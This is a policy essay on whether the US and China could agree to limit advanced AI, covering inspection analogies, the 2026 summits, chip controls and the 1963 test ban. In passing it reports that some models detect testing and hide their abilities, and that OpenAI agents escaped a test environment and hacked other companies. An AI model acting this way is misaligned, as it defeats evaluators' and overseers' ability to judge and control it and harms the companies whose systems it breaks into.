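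Models are even harder to track. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the theft doesn't show up in an inventory as missing plutonium does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to act before a model was released or stolen, whereas nuclear inspectors can sometimes catch a diversion of material before anyone builds a bomb with it.

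Private ownership of AI companies is a smaller obstacle to international inspection than people often suggest. Inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with procedures to protect confidential information. Governments ran most early nuclear programmes and could open their own facilities to inspectors, whereas an AI agency would have to enter companies worried about their secrets. Governments would need domestic laws to give inspectors access, and that problem is more political than technical.

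The lack of an agreed measure of danger is more serious. Developers set their own risk thresholds, and the panel found no standard test or outside check for them. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On one set of PhD-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to about 95%, so the test can now barely distinguish between strong models. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and might then hide what they can do, a problem that inspectors don't face with plutonium. Until there is a better measure, a treaty would have to limit computing power, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger.

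The comparison with the IAEA is most misleading about who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, keep their weapons, and it doesn't require them to accept IAEA inspections. An AGI treaty would have to start with inspections in the United States and China. A better precedent is the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

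### A CERN for AI

The UN panel gives some support to the idea of a joint laboratory modelled on CERN. It thinks frontier AI has become so expensive that developing it may require coalitions of countries or other large partners that pool their money, computing power and talent.

CERN spends less than $2 billion a year. According to Kratsios, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. No company competes with CERN to find new particles, but a joint AI laboratory would have to bid against these companies for chips and staff. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laboratory would make the race more dangerous in most cases if it joined as another competitor, and safer if it replaced several of them. Few governments could force American companies to accept being replaced.

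CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results, which would suit a laboratory that studied safety but not one that built dangerous models. A safety laboratory would be cheaper and less threatening, though it would still need access to the companies' models. Public support is uncertain too. When RAND asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI, no institution won a majority.

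### What experts expect

Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts to rate how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. The scale ranged from a separate, competing system in each major country to common rules, with enforcement, that all of them follow. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% of the 362 respondents rated coherence below 50 out of 100, and 52% rated it below 30.

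The respondents came mainly from the council's own membership. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. About three-quarters considered themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39% with the technical development of AI. The survey is best read as the view of the American foreign policy establishment, which knows a lot about how governments behave.

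These experts can be right about what governments will do even if the polls accurately measured what people want. The average preference for international rules in the seven-country experiment was also slight, and a government could easily go against a preference that weak.

Only 44% of the experts also thought protests against AI would make governance more coherent, and 35% expected them to make little difference. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make it more coherent. If they are right, governments will probably cooperate only after a disaster, which could be too late given the panel's evidence dilemma.

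Even a successful treaty could create resentment. In the survey, 43% of respondents expected a binding treaty to concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. The developing countries that asked the UN for a bigger role in AI would have good reason to object, unless the treaty also gave them access to the technology, as the nuclear treaty did.

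The experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries. Such a deal wouldn't necessarily end the fragmentation they predicted, because the two governments could limit the most capable systems while every country kept its own rules on privacy, copyright and chatbots for children.

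## The US–China talks of 2026 and the obstacles they show

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the end of the third meeting they had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government accepted any limit on what it or its companies may build.

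### What the September summit produced

During Xi's state visit of 23–25 September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. The table also includes what each side reported after Shenzhen.

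| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | The same |
| Human control (November) | Humans always involved in military decisions | AI always under human control; no mention of the military |
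| Limits on development | None | None |

The American name for the dialogue is misleading, because the dialogue is not specifically about systems far beyond human ability. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

The incident channel could be useful, but its value depends on details that the governments have not published. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the United States had proposed before the summit that the two sides send alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. Chinese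 officials would presumably have wanted to be told that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked other companies. Under the American proposal, the United States could have treated this as a domestic crime and not alerted them.

A channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they had not yet settled that agreement either.

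CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had rejected global governance of AI at the UN, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### The military pledge in Shenzhen

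The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The main report of a pledge on military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying, in the same answer, that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". An autonomous drone attack on a single truck would break the first version of the pledge but perhaps not the second.

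"Involved" is also a weak requirement. An officer who approves a list of fifty targets in a minute is involved, even with no time to check any of them. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

The official Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), contains no military pledge. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Bessent may still be right, since Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen pledge would extend that idea. But the two governments have no joint text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

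The two leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) shows that the plan covers the whole relationship between the countries, so it isn't specific to AI.

### Whether the dialogue met by November

A first exchange on AI had already taken place before the September summit. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The November meeting would have been the next one, and it was supposed to deal with specifics. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that there had been too little time for these in September. It suggests the two sides should settle:

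- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if a government doesn't report one

The deadline seems to have passed without a separate meeting. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither his account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions a session of it. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for November. Officials may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. In that case the items listed above remain undecided, and the leaders' next chance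 to settle them is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who gains more from a limit

A government can benefit from an agreement and still reject it because its rival would benefit more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 with a simple formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is what a state gains from the agreement, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* measures how much the state minds the difference. Suppose the United States gains 2 from an AI agreement and China gains 4. The agreement's value to the United States is then 2 − 2*k*, so an American government with *k* above 1 would refuse it even though it leaves the country better off.

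Now suppose the agreement also prevents a disaster, and each side values avoiding it at 10. The agreement is then worth 12 − 2*k* to the United States, which would refuse only if *k* were above 6. How much relative gains matter therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is.

American officials mostly talk as if *k* were high. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a large lead can be careful and still win. But if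 the lead is itself the defence, as Bessent says, American labs can't give up any of it to be more careful.

The United States has a large lead in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the American site's capacity, so a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the countries because it covers only one site in each. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has about five times China's computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters.

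China has plenty of electricity. Its problem is chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. That makes the design of a limit very important to Beijing:

| Limit | Effect on the American lead | Who would object more |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side adds AI chips | Stays at about five to one | China |
| Neither side trains a model above a common ceiling | Shrinks as China reaches the ceiling | The United States |

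A freeze on chips would write China's temporary disadvantage into law. A common ceiling would instead let China eventually build models as large as any American one, although American companies could still run more experiments below the ceiling and serve more customers. Plan A's ceiling might therefore appeal to Beijing, but it would be hard to sell in Washington for the same reason.

China's government doesn't accept that its companies are far behind. In *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026), a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said in July that Chinese and American companies had released comparable models at very similar times, and that some Chinese models were already in the lead. The statement was partly a defence against accusations of copying. But a government that believed it would have the same reasons to refuse a limit as any country in the lead, and one that privately doubted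 it would fear that a limit would keep China behind.

### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing national security. The Chinese government sees the restrictions as an attempt to keep China behind, so an American proposal to limit AI for everyone's safety can look like another such attempt.

The American argument that advanced chips are too dangerous to sell to China has become less convincing because the government has repeatedly changed its policy and sought a share of the sales. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December it said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share.

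On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind.

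They may be further along than that suggests. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia. It still matters for a treaty, because inspectors could compare China's declared Nvidia chips with an American company's sales records but would depend on Chinese records for Huawei's chips.

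The export controls could also help an agreement. They keep China's stock of chips smaller and therefore easier to count, and they give the United States something to offer. In late 2025, the United States suspended one of its export rules for a year as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare-earth minerals. This shows that the two sides can bargain over export controls, but it also supports the Chinese suspicion that the rules are more about leverage than safety.

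Smuggling makes the distrust worse. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips. If all of them had reached one site, they could have exceeded the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in a little over two days.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

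Smuggling is weak evidence that China would cheat on a treaty, though American politicians often treat it that way. The smugglers broke American law, and China had never promised not to buy the chips. Smuggling is better evidence that thousands of chips can disappear from official records, which would be a problem for inspectors even if Beijing meant to comply.

### Inspections and secrets

An inspector checking that a data centre is keeping to a limit has to learn something about what happens inside it, and a rival could use that knowledge. The two governments already accuse each other's companies of copying. In July 2026 senior American officials threatened to investigate and punish Chinese companies for distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. China's Ministry of Commerce called the threats "AI hegemonism" and said many American companies had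 distilled Chinese models. The US government then published a cybersecurity advisory on the subject, and the ministry responded again on 9 September in *商务部就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026).

Distillation requires only the answers a model gives to its users. An inspector who could read training code would learn far more, so a company that objects to distillation would object even more to foreign inspectors. Researchers who have drafted agreements suggest ways to reveal less, such as measuring power and network traffic, but companies and governments would have to trust the measuring equipment.

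A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip showed how hard verification could be. American lawmakers had proposed that exported AI chips report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect and could also help verify a treaty. To Chinese officials, this looked like a way to spy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited the proposals when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

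A country may also want to hide its weakness. In the missile race of the late 1950s, inspectors would have revealed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. China might similarly not want the United States to know how many working chips it has. An accurate count could reassure American officials, but they could also conclude that they didn't need to make concessions.

### Promises that depend on two leaders

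American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. They didn't hold a second round before he left office. The next official exchange took place in September 2026, and the two sides had to agree again on the purpose of a dialogue.

Expected changes of policy can damage an agreement before they happen. If China sees an even chance that the next American president will leave the deal, it has good reason to keep some chips or research in reserve. If American spies find that reserve, the president has good reason to leave. A deal meant to last until 2040 would have to survive at least three American presidential elections. China's leadership changes less often, which makes its policy steadier but also makes the deal depend heavily on one man.

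The dialogue is also tied to other disputes. It began inside the trade talks, and the leaders put off a decision on the future of their tariff truce until December. In the Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warns that the United States must do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid major disruption to the relationship. Beijing has acted on such warnings before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The AI dialogue could easily be suspended over a dispute unrelated to AI.

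Including AI in a larger bargain helps because either side can accept a bad deal on AI in return for a good one on trade. Bessent was an odd choice to discuss the loss of human control, but he was responsible for tariffs and so had something China wanted.

### Countries and models outside a deal

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development at first. But if the two countries stopped that development, the remaining developers could catch up, and companies and researchers would have a reason to move elsewhere. Developers can already use computing power located in another country, which is why the United States has rules on renting chips abroad.

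The two governments could do a lot about this if they acted together, since most other countries buy their AI chips from companies that depend on American technology. They would have a much harder time controlling the many Chinese models whose weights are already public.

China's commerce ministry said in July that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies that use them, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and warned that removing them later would take years.

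A rule against publishing the weights of very capable models would restrict China more than the United States. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers. A Chinese company with too few chips to serve customers worldwide can give its model away and let those customers supply the chips. The Chinese government would probably want something in return for accepting such a rule.

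### Signs that both governments see the danger

The best evidence that an agreement might be possible is what Chinese officials and party writers now say about losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

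Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which views the leadership approves of, so the essay makes it safer for them to raise the subject. It doesn't commit the government to anything. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control was much milder, but he is the one who makes the decisions.

China's economic planning agency also said on 3 November that the country would speed up domestic AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing welcomed the September agreement.

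On the American side, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be modest cooperation, but each government would learn what the other considers dangerous. The Trump administration has also shown that it will restrain American companies, as it did when it placed restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

So far neither government has done anything that would put it at a disadvantage if the other didn't follow. China is still trying to build enough chips to compete, and the United States tightened its controls in the same week as a friendly summit. A government that cares only about winning would act this way, but so would one that fears losing control of AI and expects its rival to keep going, as in the stag hunt. Their conduct therefore doesn't show which kind of government either one is. A better test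 would be whether one side used the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own.

### What the test ban of 1963 suggests

Rivals who distrust each other have limited dangerous technology before. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

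The three governments had been negotiating since 1958 and had wanted to ban underground tests as well. Those are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so the United States asked to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three. The governments resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. It needed no inspectors because aircraft and ground stations could detect fallout from the other tests from outside Soviet territory.

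Several other things helped. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Parents worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk, which gave politicians a reason to act. Both sides had recently finished large series of tests, so they gave up little by stopping. In June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and they signed the test ban less than seven weeks after that agreement.

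The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree, but it also shows how much they may leave out. It didn't limit the number of weapons or ban underground tests, and the United States conducted most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests underground after 1963. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb the following year.

The incident channel of 2026 resembles the hotline, but training an AI model produces nothing like nuclear fallout that a foreign aircraft could collect. Outsiders can examine a model only once a company has published it or put it on sale. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared rule of that kind would be fairly easy to check, and so would a ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models.

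Neither rule would cover the models that companies use privately to speed up their own research. These models are the AI equivalent of underground nuclear tests. Governments took another 33 years to write a treaty banning underground tests, and it has still not come into force.
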